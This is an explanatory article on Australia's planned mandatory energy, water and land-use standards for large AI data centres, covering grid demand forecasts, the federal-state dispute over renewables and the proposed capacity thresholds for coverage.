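# Australia's planned mandatory energy and water standards for large AI data centres

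## What large data centres take from the grid and the water supply

The Australian Government plans to require large new data centres to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, pay for their own grid connections and keep their water use down. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced these national requirements ("the standards") in July 2026, and state and territory leaders endorsed national standards the following month. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, the government intends to legislate in early 2027.

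A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Email, online shopping, streaming, navigation apps and hospitals all depend on them. Small data centres are either server rooms on a company's own premises ("enterprise") or sites placed close to their users ("edge"). For large ones, *Clouded future* (Engel-Mallon, Henderson and colleagues, 2026), a report for the advocacy group the Climate Council, distinguishes co-location sites, where an operator rents space to many customers, from hyperscale sites, which serve the big cloud and AI companies. A very large hyperscale site designed for training and running AI models is called an AI factory.

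AI uses far more power in the same floor space than older kinds of computing. An ordinary rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, draws 7 to 10 kilowatts, while an AI rack can draw 30 to 100, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so an AI rack can give off about as much heat as 15 to 50 household fan heaters of 2 kilowatts each, and a hall of such racks would overheat quickly if the cooling stopped. Operators cool with air, water or both, and cooling with less water generally uses more electricity.

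An AI data centre's demand on the grid depends on whether it is training models or running them. Training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, keeps thousands of specialised chips at or near full power for several days to several months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) likens the hourly load to that of a large, steady industrial plant. The load is less steady from second to second, because power drops sharply when the computation occasionally pauses to save a copy of the model, then jumps back. Power use for inference, the everyday use of a finished model, rises and falls with users' requests. An operator can in principle postpone training, but inference has to run while users wait for answers. Inference can account for as much as 90% of the energy a popular model consumes over its life.

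Training and inference both draw nearly constant power over a day. This steadiness is usually measured by the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives load factors of 98.7% for a representative day of training and 92.3% for inference. Those profiles come from a modelling tool, but Australian meter readings show a similar pattern. In its *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities*, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the main eastern grid and forecasts its demand, puts the load factor of existing data centres at close to 90%, with the lowest demand on non-working days. Demand is steady because people expect these services at any hour and expensive chips earn nothing while idle. Much of the argument over the standards comes from the mismatch between this constant demand and the output of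 solar farms, which produce nothing at night.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the example facility

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. Drawing one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. Grid connections are sized in megawatts because wires and substations have to carry the peak draw. A duty for a site to give back as much energy as it takes is measured in megawatt-hours.

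Take a hypothetical data centre of 200 MW that runs at 80% of capacity on average (from here on, the example facility). A year has 8,760 hours, so its annual use is:

200 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 1,401,600 MWh

That is about 1.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a million megawatt-hours. Engel-Mallon and colleagues equate 4 TWh with the electricity use of more than 700,000 homes. At that rate, the example facility would use as much electricity as roughly 245,000 homes.

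A 200 MW site would be larger than most data centres now in Australia but mid-sized among those developers propose. Engel-Mallon and colleagues trace the growth from a 3 MW facility in 2000 to AirTrunk's SYD1 in Sydney, which opened in 2017 with a planned 80 MW and has since grown to 130 MW. New South Wales approved a 504 MW data centre at Marsden Park in 2025. The Mamre Road proposal in the same state has a maximum of 1,200 MW, six times the 200 MW example and over 25% more than the Tomago aluminium smelter.

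The 80% figure is on the high side. AEMO estimates that in early 2026, the data centres now operating on the eastern grid used only 27% of the connection capacity that network companies had reserved for them. Operators often take five to ten years to fill a site, and they deliberately keep spare capacity. AEMO expects even a mature fleet to average 45% to 51%. At 50%, the example facility would use 876,000 MWh a year instead of 1.4 million. But a fleet average combines half-empty cloud data centres with heavily used AI sites. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) used measured server power to simulate whole facilities and found that, with every server in use, they reached 73% and 80% of their rated power, excluding cooling. An 80% average over the year therefore describes a very busy AI site and is closer to an upper limit than a typical case. If the site runs below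 80%, any figure calculated from annual energy falls in proportion.

### How the grid and its prices work

Most Australians get their electricity from the National Electricity Market (NEM), which is both a physical grid and a wholesale market. It covers the east and south of the country, with about 40,000 km of transmission lines serving over 23 million people. Western Australia and the Northern Territory have separate systems. In the wholesale market, generators offer power at a price, and every five minutes the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The most expensive offer accepted sets the price for everyone in that region. Retailers and large users sign longer-term contracts to protect themselves from price swings. The network companies that run the poles and wires are monopolies, so the Australian Energy Regulator limits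 the revenue they may collect. Customers pay that revenue through network charges, on top of the price of energy.

A large new customer therefore affects bills in two ways. If no new power plants come with it, AEMO has to call on more expensive offers more often, which raises the wholesale price. But each user's network charges can fall, because a power line costs much the same whether it is busy or half idle. In the *Press conference announcing Data Centre Expectations*, held in March 2026 with the industry minister, Tim Ayres, the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, argued that more volume through a system of fixed costs leaves each user with a smaller share. He was responding to a journalist's concern that new load means more demand for the same supply. Both can be right, because the journalist's concern applies to wholesale prices and Charlton's argument to network charges.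 His argument also holds only while the existing lines have spare capacity. If a data centre needs new lines, the total cost rises and someone has to pay the increase.

### How many there are, and how many may come

Worldwide electricity demand from data centres rose 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026) counts about 165 data centres in operation and 225 in development in the National Electricity Market. New South Wales accounts for 66% of current data centre demand in that market and Victoria for 30%.

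Other counts differ. Engel-Mallon and colleagues, using industry data, count at least 162 data centres operating across all of Australia and around 90 on the way, while the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, reports more than 250 existing facilities. The number of buildings is a poor guide to electricity use, because one may draw four hundred times as much as another. The 165 sites together used about 5 TWh in the year to June 2026, an average of roughly 3.5 MW each. The example facility would use more than a quarter of that total.

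AEMO prepares its data centre forecast with the consultancy Oxford Economics. It publishes three scenarios and treats "Step Change" as the most likely. The figures below are in TWh for the NEM and come from Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026).

| Year to June | Slower Growth | Step Change | Accelerated Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 20.1 |
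| 2036 | 15.1 | 33.7 | 52.5 |

In the middle scenario, data centres use 7.8% of grid electricity in 2030 and 13% in 2036, up from about 3% today. The increase over the decade equals the electricity use of about twenty example facilities.

The percentages are shares of "operational consumption", the electricity that power stations and other sizeable generators send into the grid over a year. This excludes the rooftop solar power that households use themselves and the power that large batteries and pumped hydro take in to store. Data centres' 2036 share of all the electricity that consumers use, including their own solar power, would be about 11%. Information Age wrongly described the 2036 share of operational consumption as a share of the grid's capacity, which is measured in megawatts. Data centres would still rank third in 2036, behind ordinary businesses at 39% and large industrial plants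 at 21%.

In 2025 AEMO expected data centres to use nearly 12 TWh of electricity in 2030 and to pass 34 TWh only around 2050. A year later it expected them to reach 34 TWh by 2036. Oxford Economics puts the upward revision at 31% for 2030 and 47% for 2036. The main reason is a longer list of proposed projects, but some of the increase probably comes from changes to the forecasters' model. They now assume that electricity use per dollar of digital services will rise faster in the near term. They have also added a component for foreign customers whose computing Australia might host, on which there is very little public data.

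Nobody knows how many of the proposed sites developers will build. The 225 projects have asked for 67 gigawatts (GW) of connection capacity, up from 38 GW a year before (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts). If all of them went ahead and used half their capacity, they would consume about 290 TWh a year, more than the roughly 180 TWh that the entire NEM now draws from the grid. Not all of them will go ahead. Developers have since cancelled about 36% of the projects on AEMO's 2025 list, including over 30% of those classed as "committed", which typically means that a connection agreement is in place.

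The industry calls requests for grid capacity that will never be used "phantom demand". Several developers may apply separately for connections to serve the same customer, and some apply before they have settled planning or finance. Oxford Economics' *Surging data centre connection requests drive phantom demand for power* estimated that six of every seven megawatts requested in the 2025 round would never appear on the grid. The industry itself expects less than a tenth of the roughly 20 GW in its pipeline for New South Wales and Victoria to come online by 2030.

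AEMO gives each project a probability of going ahead, then averages the result with a separate forecast of economic demand for digital services. This is a sensible way to discount a queue full of speculative applications, but the probabilities are based on how projects fared over a single year, from 2025 to 2026. Oxford Economics itself expects them to become more robust only as more years of data come in.

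The forecast could also be too low. AEMO says it knows of more interest in Queensland than the forecast includes. The New Daily (2026) noted that the forecast does not model the proposed renewable energy requirements, which could change how many projects go ahead and where. A single customer could also make the forecast wrong. According to state government emails obtained by ABC News and cited by Information Age, the AI company Anthropic hoped to place up to 5 GW of training capacity in New South Wales. At 80% use, that capacity would consume 35 TWh a year, slightly more than the middle forecast for every data centre in the NEM in 2036.

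### The March 2026 Expectations

On 23 March 2026 the federal government published its first response to this growth, the voluntary *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (the Expectations). The short document follows from the government's National AI Plan of December 2025. It covers new and expanded co-location sites, hyperscale sites and AI factories, but excludes small edge sites and enterprise data centres on a company's own premises.

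Under the five Expectations, data centres should serve the national interest, including security and Australian control over data; support the energy transition; use water sustainably; invest in Australian skills and jobs; and strengthen local research, for instance by giving start-ups and researchers computing time on favourable terms.

The standards would turn the energy and water parts into duties. A new data centre should put no upward pressure on energy prices. It should secure new clean generation "and/or storage" to offset its demand, cover its share of network costs, use efficient technology and improve its ability to reduce or shift electricity use when the grid is under strain (demand flexibility). On water, it should choose efficient cooling, use non-drinking water where possible, pay its share of the cost of pipes and plant, prepare for drought and report its water use.

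The verb throughout is "should", and there are no numbers. Asked why, Charlton said that data centres vary too much by location and design for a single metric, and that a common minimum might end up as a low bar. This reasoning has some merit, at least for water, because a target that makes sense in a wet region may be pointless or harmful in a dry one. It is weaker for energy, because a rule that a site must match 100% of its own use scales with the site's size.

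Ministers also described the Expectations in stronger terms than the document supports. Charlton told reporters that they "require" data centres to meet all of their new power demand from additional renewable sources. Ayres, Bowen and Charlton wrote in their media release, *An Australian approach to AI*, that the government expects operators to underwrite new renewable supply by committing money or a long-term purchase contract so that someone can finance and build a new plant. The document specifies no quantity and accepts storage as an alternative to generation. Batteries can be very useful to the grid but don't generate electricity, so a developer could plausibly claim to meet the Expectation without adding any renewable energy.

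As an incentive, the government said it would prioritise the proposals most closely aligned with the Expectations in Commonwealth regulatory assessments, and would not prioritise energy-intensive proposals that were not aligned. It would also work with the states and territories to build the Expectations into their own processes. The document states that it does not change existing legal obligations, so a developer who ignored it would break no law and might at worst wait longer for an assessment.

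Even that threat was slight for many projects, because faster federal assessment does little for a developer who hardly needs federal approval. Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Great expectations*, a note for the law firm Clayton Utz, that the states and territories control development approvals for data centres, and that a few of the Expectations, such as paying connection costs, repeated rules already in force. In December 2026 researchers from UNSW Sydney, the University of Melbourne and elsewhere compared the Expectations with existing law. One of them, Sonia Qadir, told Climate Control News that federal law covers data management and cybersecurity but little else, unless a project threatens a nationally protected ecosystem.

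Environmental groups objected on the day the expectations for data centres were published. WWF-Australia (2026) was the mildest. In *WWF Welcomes Release of Expectations for Resource-Hungry Data Centres*, it called them a welcome and overdue signal that governments now had to turn into enforceable rules. Greenpeace Australia Pacific (2026) called them seriously inadequate and saw no reason why large technology companies would do the right thing just because a government asked them to. Adam Bandt, head of the Australian Conservation Foundation, told Information Age that they were a "vague policy intervention" and that the law should require anyone who builds a data centre to build the renewable plant and water recycling to serve it.

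Belinda Dennett, chief executive of the trade body Data Centres Australia, called the exclusion of on-premises data centres a significant omission. By the group's figures, these centres hold about 80% of the country's computing capacity and can be up to 67% less energy-efficient than purpose-built sites, so rules that burden only the efficient operators might discourage companies from moving their computing to more efficient sites. The figures warrant some caution because the group's members sell the space those companies would move into. The argument also concerns electricity demand from old, scattered sites more than the very large new connections that have driven up AEMO's forecast.

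Engel-Mallon and colleagues report that Anthropic agreed with the government to align with the Expectations and that Microsoft affirmed its commitment to them. But Michael Richardson, another of the UNSW researchers, told Climate Control News that regulators have few ways to hold developers to such promises. He and his colleagues want binding national minimum standards that the states can raise.

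## What the government announced in July and August 2026

On 15 July 2026, less than four months after the government published the voluntary Expectations, Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI" that would bring them into a single mandatory framework in law. The same package is to cover copyright and conditions on AI training. In the speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney, he argued for acting early. He said AI companies need land, energy and computing sites, and a country that has these can set terms only before the companies have built "whatever they want, wherever they want". He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the design of the standards.

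### The July commitments

Albanese promised to legally require "the next generation of large-scale data centres" to underwrite new power supply. A company can underwrite a power plant it doesn't own by signing a long-term contract for the plant's output.

He gave no quantity for underwriting, but a second commitment requires data centres to be "net-generators, not net-users", putting at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. For the example facility, that is at least 1.4 TWh a year. He did not say over what period the energy supplied must match the energy used. If the period is a year, a data centre could meet the target with a solar farm that produces nothing at night.

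A third commitment partly fills that gap. Data centres are to build new renewable generation and "firming", meaning capacity such as batteries, pumped hydro or gas that supplies power when wind and solar do not. Most of the August dispute was over the word "renewable". Without that word, a developer could underwrite a new gas plant, return as much energy as the site used and still meet the other two duties.

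Data centres must pay their full share of grid connection costs so that none of the cost is passed on to homes or businesses. Albanese added that they must not increase power prices for Australians. This second requirement is harder to write into law than the first, because no single company controls the wholesale price of electricity.

Data centres must minimise their water use, pay for any extra water infrastructure and make the most of the energy they use. None of these requirements includes a number. Albanese also promised clear rules about where large data centres go, and said that Australia has enough room that they need not compete with new housing. *Nine governments, one rulebook*, a note for Clayton Utz by Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), calls land use the newest and least developed part of the plan. In return, Albanese offered developers quicker approvals and a simpler way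 to show that they comply.

The media release that Albanese, Ayres and Charlton issued the same day is narrower. *AI in Australia's interests* lists a legal obligation to underwrite new power supply, full payment of connection costs, water efficiency and joint work with the states on location. It also adds a duty that was not in the speech, to reduce power use when the grid needs it. But it doesn't mention renewables, firming or net generation. A release is a summary, so the omission doesn't prove that ministers had doubts in July. Still, the two official versions differed, because only the speech ruled out a data centre supplied entirely by new gas plants.

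### The energy ministers split

Before the speech, federal, state and territory energy ministers had already agreed on 8 May that data centres should fully offset their electricity demand with additional renewable generation and firming. According to W.Media's *Australian ministers back push for new rules* (2026), every jurisdiction except Queensland supported the agreement. The ministers then asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the eastern grid, how to put the agreement into practice.

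When the ministers met again on 28 July, the Northern Territory had joined Queensland in opposition. W.Media's *Australian AI data centre framework faces state split over renewable requirements* (2026) lists what the two opposed:

- the federal AI standards themselves;
- the federal commitment to legislate a duty to underwrite new renewable supply;
- regulatory arrangements to make data centres in the National Electricity Market offset their demand with new renewable generation in the same state or territory;
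- changes to the National Electricity Rules that would treat large data centres as market participants and make them prove they had secured renewables, firming and demand flexibility.

The other governments went ahead on all four. Queensland dissented from the whole communiqué. Argus Media's *Australian data centre green push on despite opposition* (2026) reported that Queensland's treasurer and energy minister, David Janetzki, said the next day that the state would not support "underdeveloped ideas that hand increased power to Canberra".

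The July plan already had some flexibility. A jurisdiction could opt out of the requirement for local renewables, for instance if it was too small to host them. *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery*, by Reid, Solia and colleagues (2026) for the law firm MinterEllison, quotes the communiqué. The quoted wording does not make clear how much of the requirement an opt-out would remove. The example of a small jurisdiction suggests that the data centre would still need renewables but could put them elsewhere. States could also set stricter rules of their own.

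The Climate Council, which campaigns for a renewables requirement, had released polling before the meeting. According to PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks*, 82% of Australians agreed that governments should make new data centres pay for enough extra renewable energy and storage to match their use. This is good evidence that the general idea is popular. However, the question was easy to agree with because it put the whole cost on data centre companies, so the result gives little idea of how people would weigh renewables against lost investment or a cheaper source of power.

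### Canberra's threat to override the states

Chris Bowen, the federal climate change and energy minister, responded to the two governments at the National Press Club on 5 August. He said the Commonwealth would not let a state undercut the others in a "race to the bottom", Rintoul reported in *‘It’s on me’*. PV Tech's *States will be free to add more rigorous requirements* reports that states could exceed the national rule but not weaken it, and that the federal government would use its powers over the grid operator and the AEMC to ensure new data centres connected only on terms consistent with that rule. Bowen also said the Northern Territory's plans to run data centres on shale gas would conflict with the standards, according to a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Australia's New Data Centers Must be Majority Renewable Powered, Says Minister*.

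The Commonwealth does not have primary control over electricity, and the eastern grid runs on uniform legislation that the participating states and the Australian Capital Territory each adopted. Dan Tehan, the federal opposition's energy spokesman, asked which power Bowen meant to use to impose the standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules*, reported that Tehan suggested it might be the corporations power, which lets the federal parliament make laws about trading, financial and foreign companies. Albanese confirmed on 26 August that the government would use that power. Mansour and colleagues thought it unclear whether the Commonwealth could have overridden unwilling states.

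The answer probably depends on how the drafters write the duty. A rule about what a data centre company must buy is much easier to justify under the corporations power than a rule about how a state must run its power system. The Northern Territory has a weaker legal position than Queensland because the Constitution gives the federal parliament a general power to make laws for territories.

### The case for each side

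Queensland owns much of its electricity generation, transmission and distribution, and its premier, David Crisafulli, argued that this lets the state government manage the energy mix directly. He wanted a technology-neutral rule that would count coal and gas alongside renewables. On 25 August he told the state parliament that the choice belonged to Queensland and not to a federal minister "driven by ideology", Information Age reported. The federal opposition leader, Angus Taylor, also argued for technology neutrality, saying that a plan without it would raise energy prices for everyone.

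If the purpose of the standards is to stop data centres from taking power that households would otherwise use, any new plant of the right size and reliability helps, whatever its fuel. Requiring the plant to be renewable serves a different purpose, cutting emissions. Alison Reeve of the Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, argues that the duty to bring new power could be technology-neutral if Australia limited emissions from electricity generally. Australia has no such limit, so a neutral rule would leave the emissions from new gas or coal power for data centres unrestricted.

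Queensland's argument is weaker for existing power stations. A contract with an old coal plant adds no supply, and the data centre competes with the plant's other customers. Bowen warned on 25 August that Queensland's approach would raise the state's wholesale electricity prices by 13%, according to Riley's opinion column in The Nightly, *Chris Bowen’s embarrassing backdown as green data dream takes major blow*. Any such estimate depends heavily on how many data centres Queensland attracts and how much spare output its power stations have.

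Northern Territory Chief Minister Lia Finocchiaro accepted national rules on water, location and data security, but not on energy. The territory argues that an energy rule designed for the eastern grid doesn't suit a place outside it. It has its own small, publicly owned electricity system and a large new source of gas in the Beetaloo Basin, which began supplying Darwin shortly after National Cabinet met. Finocchiaro said that before this supply began, the territory had kept tanks of diesel ready because it was short of gas.

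She also had a specific project in mind, a gas-powered AI data centre near Darwin, for which Beetaloo Digital has exclusive rights to investigate a site. *Six weeks after Albanese pledged renewable-powered data centres* (George, 2026) puts the project's cost at A$40 billion. The data centre would need up to 2 GW, ten times as much as the example facility and more than six times the peak demand of Darwin and Katherine combined. Justine Davis, an independent member of the territory's parliament, wants a moratorium and a public inquiry, partly because the government has not disclosed how much water it has promised to developers.

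The Beetaloo proposal is a difficult case for the July wording because the data centre would generate power on site. If it never drew from the grid, it would owe nothing under a net-generator obligation, and its new gas plant would count as new supply. Only the renewables requirement would be an obstacle.

Industry minister Ayres gave the federal reply on the morning of the National Cabinet meeting. In *Interview with Tom Crowley, ABC Radio National, Breakfast*, he said that a data centre was no different from any other large industrial user. He pointed to the Boyne aluminium smelter, Queensland's largest industrial consumer of electricity, which the two governments plan to run on wind and solar backed by batteries and gas because that is the cheapest combination. He also doubted that anyone would build a data centre that ran only on gas, since buyers wait about five years for a turbine.

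### What National Cabinet agreed

National Cabinet is the regular meeting of the prime minister, state premiers and territory chief ministers. Its agreements are political and have no legal force. On 26 August, all nine leaders signed a communiqué in which the Commonwealth committed to working with the states and territories on "consistent mandatory standards for data centre energy, water and land-use". The communiqué (National Cabinet, 2026) has very little detail compared with the July texts.

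| Commitment | Speech, 15 July | Media release, 15 July | Communiqué, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwrite new power supply | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Pay full share of grid connection | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Return at least as much energy as taken | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Build new renewables and firming | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Reduce power use when the grid needs it | No | Yes | Not specified |
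| Minimise water use | Yes | Yes | Water standards, no content given |
| Pay for extra water infrastructure | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Location | Clear rules | Joint work with the states | Land-use standards, no content given |

In the AI part of the communiqué, the leaders agreed that AI is a generational opportunity and that large data centres have material effects on energy, water and land that governments need to manage. The rest of that part records what the Commonwealth will do or intends to do. The word "renewable" does not appear anywhere in the AI part, and the leaders set no rule about prices. Mansour and colleagues describe the result as the first time that all governments have committed to a common set of mandatory standards, which is generous because those standards do not exist yet.

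The leaders referred to the framework "announced by the Prime Minister on 15 July 2026", so a federal minister could argue that the July commitments still stand. Queensland could reply that it agreed to standards for "energy" and nothing more specific. Reeve thought the careful wording let every leader claim success but left it unclear which rules would apply.

The communiqué is more definite about how federal and state law would work together. Commonwealth legislation would "complement, not duplicate" state planning and approvals. Mansour and colleagues take this to mean that a developer would have to meet the national standards and still obtain the usual state planning and environmental approvals.

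### What each side said it had won

At a press conference straight after the meeting, Albanese claimed "buy-in" from every jurisdiction. He said Australia would avoid having eight different systems while recognising "in a flexible way" that the states were not all the same. His one concrete example was Queensland, where he said any surplus power "could be available" to data centres because the power system is publicly owned. He did not say who would decide whether there was a surplus.

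At the same press conference, Crisafulli said the outcome let Queensland control its own energy mix. A few days later, at a joint appearance with the federal resources minister, Finocchiaro said the prime minister had recognised that data centres in the territory could run on Beetaloo gas (transcript in King, *Press conference, Northern Territory*). South Australia's Labor premier, Peter Malinauskas, however, told the ABC that leaders had agreed renewables would be the main source of power for data centres, and that the federal government had no need to override anyone, according to InDaily Queensland's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026).

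Two days after the meeting, Bowen denied that there were any exceptions. ESD News' *Bowen insists no ‘carve-outs’ in data centre legislation* reported his statement that the law would require "100% renewables backed by firming" everywhere. The only change was that a state-owned electricity company could apply to the Commonwealth for permission if it believed it could supply power more cheaply than renewables. Country News quoted him as saying, "We say, 'OK, prove it'." The Australian Energy Regulator would assess the claim and the Commonwealth would decide.

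Bowen's version is compatible with Albanese's, since both start from public ownership, but it is much harder to reconcile with the claims of the Queensland and Northern Territory governments. Crisafulli spoke of control, but Bowen described an application that the federal government could refuse. The Beetaloo project may not qualify to apply, because Bowen limited applications to state-owned companies and a private developer is proposing the data centre and its gas plant. When a journalist asked whether Bowen or the prime minister was right, Finocchiaro replied that she sat in National Cabinet and Bowen did not. King said only that there would be a national framework and that "how it applies may alter".

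The proposed test also has a gap, because power that is cheaper for the data centre is not necessarily cheaper for everyone else. A state generator could sell a data centre the output of an old coal plant at a low price and leave its other customers to buy from more expensive sources. Country News reports that each jurisdiction would also have to show that a new data centre will provide its own power without pushing up prices. If the bill includes both conditions, this one would be more demanding.

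Environmental groups and the federal opposition both called the outcome a retreat, but the opposition welcomed it. In the Australian Greens' *PM’s data centre backflip is a climate and energy disaster* (2026), Senator Sarah Hanson-Young said Albanese had "caved into the fossil fuel industry and big tech at the first hurdle" and called for a moratorium on very large data centres until the rules were settled. The party also used Bowen's 13% warning to criticise the government in *PM’s data centre capitulation will push Queensland power bills up* (2026). In *Albanese and Bowen rolled over renewables-only data centre plan*, Tehan approved of the result and said states should be free to choose the energy sources that suited them.

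Both statements are right that the government made a concession. Before 26 August, Bowen had told the Northern Territory that its gas plans conflicted with the standards, and by 28 August there was a formal route for fossil-fuelled supply. But both statements date from 27 August or earlier, before Bowen explained that the Commonwealth would keep the final say. The Climate Council's *Confirmation on renewable-powered data centres welcome, but risks remain* responded to his explanation and is more accurate. The group welcomed the renewables requirement but objected that case-by-case exceptions would create uncertainty.

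The exception may matter less in practice than the argument over it suggests. Reeve notes that 85% of proposed data centres are in Sydney and Melbourne, close to their users. She also doubts that many applicants could pass a price test, since gas is the most expensive form of generation, new coal costs more than new renewables, and solar is cheaper than even existing coal for much of the day. Training sites are the most likely to be built outside Sydney and Melbourne, because they do not need to be near users. Queensland already has an A$31.9 billion proposal in the Western Downs.

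### The timetable

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) held a public consultation from 18 September to 9 October. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) lists "energy use and renewable energy requirements" among the topics, along with water, location, skills and the size at which the rules would apply. The paper did not settle the August argument, and Hannam (2026) reported in *Massive loophole*, on the day the consultation opened, that it had raised new doubts about the government's commitment to renewables.

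Albanese said on 26 August that he expected draft legislation by the end of the year. That appears to be the latest public statement on timing, and the government does not seem to have released a draft by early December. In July, Albanese spoke of bringing a bill to Parliament early in 2027, but according to the July release, the standards would be "legislated" by then. These timelines could differ by months, because a bill has to pass both houses.

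Labor does not have a majority in the Senate, so it will need votes from either the Greens or the opposition to pass a bill. Hanson-Young has said the Greens will demand enforceable renewable energy requirements. Tehan wants the states to choose their own energy sources.

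## Which data centres would be covered and who would enforce the rules

The September consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), proposes requiring large data centres to help the energy transition, minimise water use, impose no net costs on consumers and communities, engage with local residents and councils, and help train workers.

Not every site would face all five. Mills (2026), in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, reported that the paper sets tiers by capacity:

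| Capacity | Reported duties |
|---|---|
| Below 30 MW | None |
| 30 to 100 MW | Baseline energy and water requirements |
| Above 100 MW, or a portfolio of 150 MW | Heavier obligations, including community engagement and workforce development |

International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) gives the same 30 MW minimum. The two higher figures come only from Mills. PM&C asked the public for views on the thresholds, so all three could change before the bill appears.

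Mills does not say which tier the requirement to impose no net costs applies to. This requirement matters more to most households than the community and workforce duties because it is meant to protect their bills. If it applied only above 100 MW, a 90 MW site could connect without meeting it. It would make more sense to include it in the baseline energy duties, since a new substation costs other customers the same whatever the size of the data centre that needed it.

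The tiers depend on the size of data centres, not on what their computers do, so a 40 MW site running banking software would have the same energy and water duties as one training an AI model. Companies that train large models would face separate conditions. The consultation paper groups these under security and safety, local research and skills, and support for the creative and media sectors. International Business Times reports that the companies would have to tell federal authorities about certain AI incidents.

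Mansour and colleagues expect the standards to exclude small edge sites and enterprise data centres, as the Expectations do. The enterprise exclusion will need a careful definition, because nobody intends to exempt an AI company that builds a 300 MW campus to train its own models, yet that company is also running its own computers on its own premises.

### How much the 30 MW floor leaves out

The floor would exempt most data centres like those Australia has now. The 165 sites on the eastern grid draw an average of about 3.5 MW each, which is about 27% of the grid capacity that network companies have reserved for them, so the average connection is only about 13 MW.

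Proposed sites are much larger. Developers have requested 67 GW for the 225 projects in development, an average of nearly 300 MW each. Even if almost all of these projects were just under the 30 MW floor, they would total less than 7 GW, so the floor can exempt at most a tenth of the requested capacity. The exempt share of what developers eventually build could be higher, because some of the largest requests are probably speculative.

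Whether a data centre is covered, and in which tier, depends on what the law measures. A building with 24 MW of servers that needs another 30% for cooling and other equipment draws about 31 MW, so it falls below the floor if the law counts only the computing equipment and above it if the law counts the whole site. The gap between reserved capacity and actual use is larger. A site with a 110 MW connection at 27% use draws just under 30 MW, so it would be in the top tier if the law went by connection size but would have no obligations if the law went by average use.

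Connection capacity is probably a better test than actual use for deciding which data centres are covered. The figure is in a contract before the site opens, and an operator can't change it by running the servers less. Actual use is the better basis for calculating how much electricity an operator must replace, since the operator of a half-empty site should not have to replace electricity it never used.

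### Five test cases

The table applies the reported tiers to five cases. The energy figures assume each site runs at 80% of capacity, as the example facility does.

| Case | Electricity use per year | Duties under the reported tiers |
|---|---|---|
| One 29 MW site | 0.20 TWh | None |
| Three 50 MW sites with one owner | 1.05 TWh | Energy and water at each site; community and workforce duties if the sites count as a 150 MW portfolio |
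| One 200 MW site (the example facility) | 1.40 TWh | All |
| An 80 MW site that adds 50 MW | 0.35 TWh for the addition, 0.91 TWh for the whole site | Depends on how the law counts expansions |
| A 200 MW building with several tenants | 1.40 TWh | All, but it is unclear which company owes them |

The 29 MW site would use as much electricity as about 35,000 homes but have no obligations under the standards. At 30 MW, the operator could have to replace all 210,240 MWh the site uses in a year. A developer near the threshold would have a strong reason to stop at 29 MW, or to split a larger project. Six separate 29 MW buildings would use 1.2 TWh a year, not much less than the example facility. Mills reports that sites below 30 MW are excluded but does not say whether they would still count towards an owner's portfolio. The simplest protection against splitting would be to treat neighbouring buildings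 as one data centre if they share an owner or a grid connection.

For the three 50 MW sites, the portfolio rule affects only the community and workforce duties, because each site is already above the 30 MW threshold for the energy and water duties. The sites total exactly 150 MW, and it is unclear whether that is enough to trigger the rule. Mills writes of data centres "exceeding 100MW, or a cumulative portfolio of 150MW", which could mean a portfolio that reaches 150 MW or one that goes over it. The bill will also have to specify whether existing sites count and whether a parent company must include sites owned by its subsidiaries. Without a rule on subsidiaries, an owner could avoid the portfolio threshold by registering a new company for each site.

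The example facility's 200 MW capacity is well above every threshold, but a new site fills slowly. In its first year the facility might draw 25 MW, which is below the floor if the law goes by actual use. International Business Times reports that sites would have to become net producers of clean energy "over time", which suggests a phase-in. The length of that phase-in would greatly affect the cost.

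Expansions of existing sites are harder to deal with. The 80 MW site in the table grows by 50 MW, as much as AirTrunk's SYD1 in Sydney has. If that expansion took place after the standards began, the law could exempt it as part of an existing site, in which case the operator would owe no energy. It could instead count only the extra 50 MW, for 350,400 MWh a year, or count all 130 MW, which would put the site in the top tier and require 911,040 MWh a year. Counting only the addition seems the fairest basis for the energy duty, because the original 80 MW was built under different rules. But an operator could then add 25 MW at a time and never reach the minimum size for coverage, unless the law added up all expansions since the standards began.

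Sites that have planning approval but haven't opened may matter more than expansions. At 80% use, the 504 MW Marsden Park project would consume 3.5 TWh a year, as much as two and a half example facilities. Albanese promised rules for "the next generation" of large data centres, which could mean sites that apply for approval, start construction or open after the law begins. Exempting sites that apply before then would protect investors who made their plans under the old rules. It would also leave out much of the growth that led the government to act, and give developers a reason to hurry their applications before the bill passes.

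### When the owner and the computing company are different

International Business Times reports that the energy duties would fall on "operators", which in a co-location data centre could mean either the landlord or the tenants. The landlord usually owns the building, the cooling and the grid connection, while the tenants own the servers and decide how hard to run them.

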